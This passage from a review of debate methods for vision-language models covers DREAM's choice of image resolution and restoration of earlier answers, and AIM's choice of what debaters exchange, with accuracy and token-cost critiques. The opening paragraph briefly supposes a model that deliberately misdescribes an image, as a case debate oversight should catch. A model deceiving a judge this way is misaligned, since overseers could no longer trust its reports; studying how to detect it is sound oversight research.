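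This doesn't show how well the method detects deception. A debate could do little to raise an honest model's test score and still help a judge notice when a model deliberately misdescribes an image. The second ability matters more for oversight, and accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor measure of it.

### Choosing the image resolution

A debater can't point to a detail it can't make out, so DREAM chooses the image size for each question before a consensus debate begins. Three copies of a model first answer separately, each with the image at a different size, such as half, original and double. The system measures each copy's uncertainty from the probabilities that copy gave to the words in its answer. It then uses the sizes that produced confident answers, or several sizes if no copy was confident.

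DREAM also tries to stop models from giving up correct answers under pressure. If a copy becomes much less certain by the end of the debate, the system replaces that copy's final answer with the answer from its most confident earlier round. A judge model then decides among the copies' answers. The method is still a form of consensus debate because the judge combines the answers rather than supervising stronger debaters.

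Compared with ordinary consensus debate, DREAM raised average accuracy from 47.0% to 50.2% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 48.9% to 51.4% with InternVL3-8B. Choosing the resolution accounted for 1.3 and 0.7 points of these gains, respectively, and restoring earlier answers accounted for the rest.

A further test suggests that the choice of resolution matters even less. Nguyen and colleagues ran varied consensus debates with three models and kept the restoring step throughout. Average accuracy was 49.7% when every image was half size and 49.5% when every image was double size. Choosing a size for each question raised accuracy to 50.2%, a gain of only about half a percentage point, even though some questions surely need fine detail.

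The restoring step is sensitive to the setting that controls how much certainty a copy must lose before the system intervenes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.2% at the chosen value of 0.5, but 43.3% at 0.25 and 45.3% at 1.0, both below the 47.0% for a debate without DREAM. A poor setting could easily reduce accuracy on new questions.

The published rule for confidence also conflicts with the reported results. A copy counts as confident if its uncertainty is at least one standard deviation below the average for the three copies. Unless all three scores are identical, at most one copy can meet that condition. Yet Nguyen and colleagues report that on 64% of MathVision questions, the system took the route meant for two or more confident copies that disagree. At least some of the experiments must have used a different rule.

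DREAM beat a vote of five by six points. The DREAM study's scores for direct answers and votes are identical to those in M3MAD-Bench for all four models that appear in both, so the vote has the same weakness on PathVQA. Without PathVQA, DREAM's lead over the vote falls to 4.3 points, which is still larger than the lead of ordinary debate. However, DREAM used about 31,000 tokens per question with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 21,400 for ordinary debate, and it still needs to be tested against a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

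### Choosing what the debaters exchange

*AIM* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) examines what models send one another during a debate. The models can exchange written arguments, a graph of the objects in the image and their relations, or cropped regions of the image. On GQA, a collection of questions about everyday scenes, debates using text alone were 68.9% accurate. Exchanging image regions instead gave 71.2%, and using both gave 77.6% with slightly fewer tokens than text alone. Sending only the coordinates of a region lowered accuracy, so the models seem to benefit from seeing the crop, not just from knowing where to look.

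AIM chooses among seven combinations of text, graphs and regions for each question. A single model answers first, then lists possible errors in its answer and regions that could help. A small program uses this information to predict how accurate each combination would be and how many resources it would use. Of the combinations that seem accurate enough, it selects the one that uses the fewest resources.

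AIM averaged 86.5% on four collections of image questions, compared with 84.1% for the best fixed combination for each collection. A simpler version that considered mainly the type of question reached 85.6%, about two-thirds of the gain. Text and image regions usually worked best for questions about objects and actions, while questions about counting and position more often needed a graph and image regions.

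To train this program for images, Fan and colleagues had to run all seven kinds of debate on 500 other questions. AIM also holds a debate for every question. Fan and colleagues point to a separate method, iMAD, that starts a debate only when it is likely to help.

The main results compare AIM with other debates, not with a single answer or a vote, so the gains show that some ways of exchanging visual evidence work better than others. A debate on GQA used about 6,300 tokens per question with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which might be enough for several independent answers from the same model. If a vote among those answers did as well as AIM, the exchange would be unnecessary.
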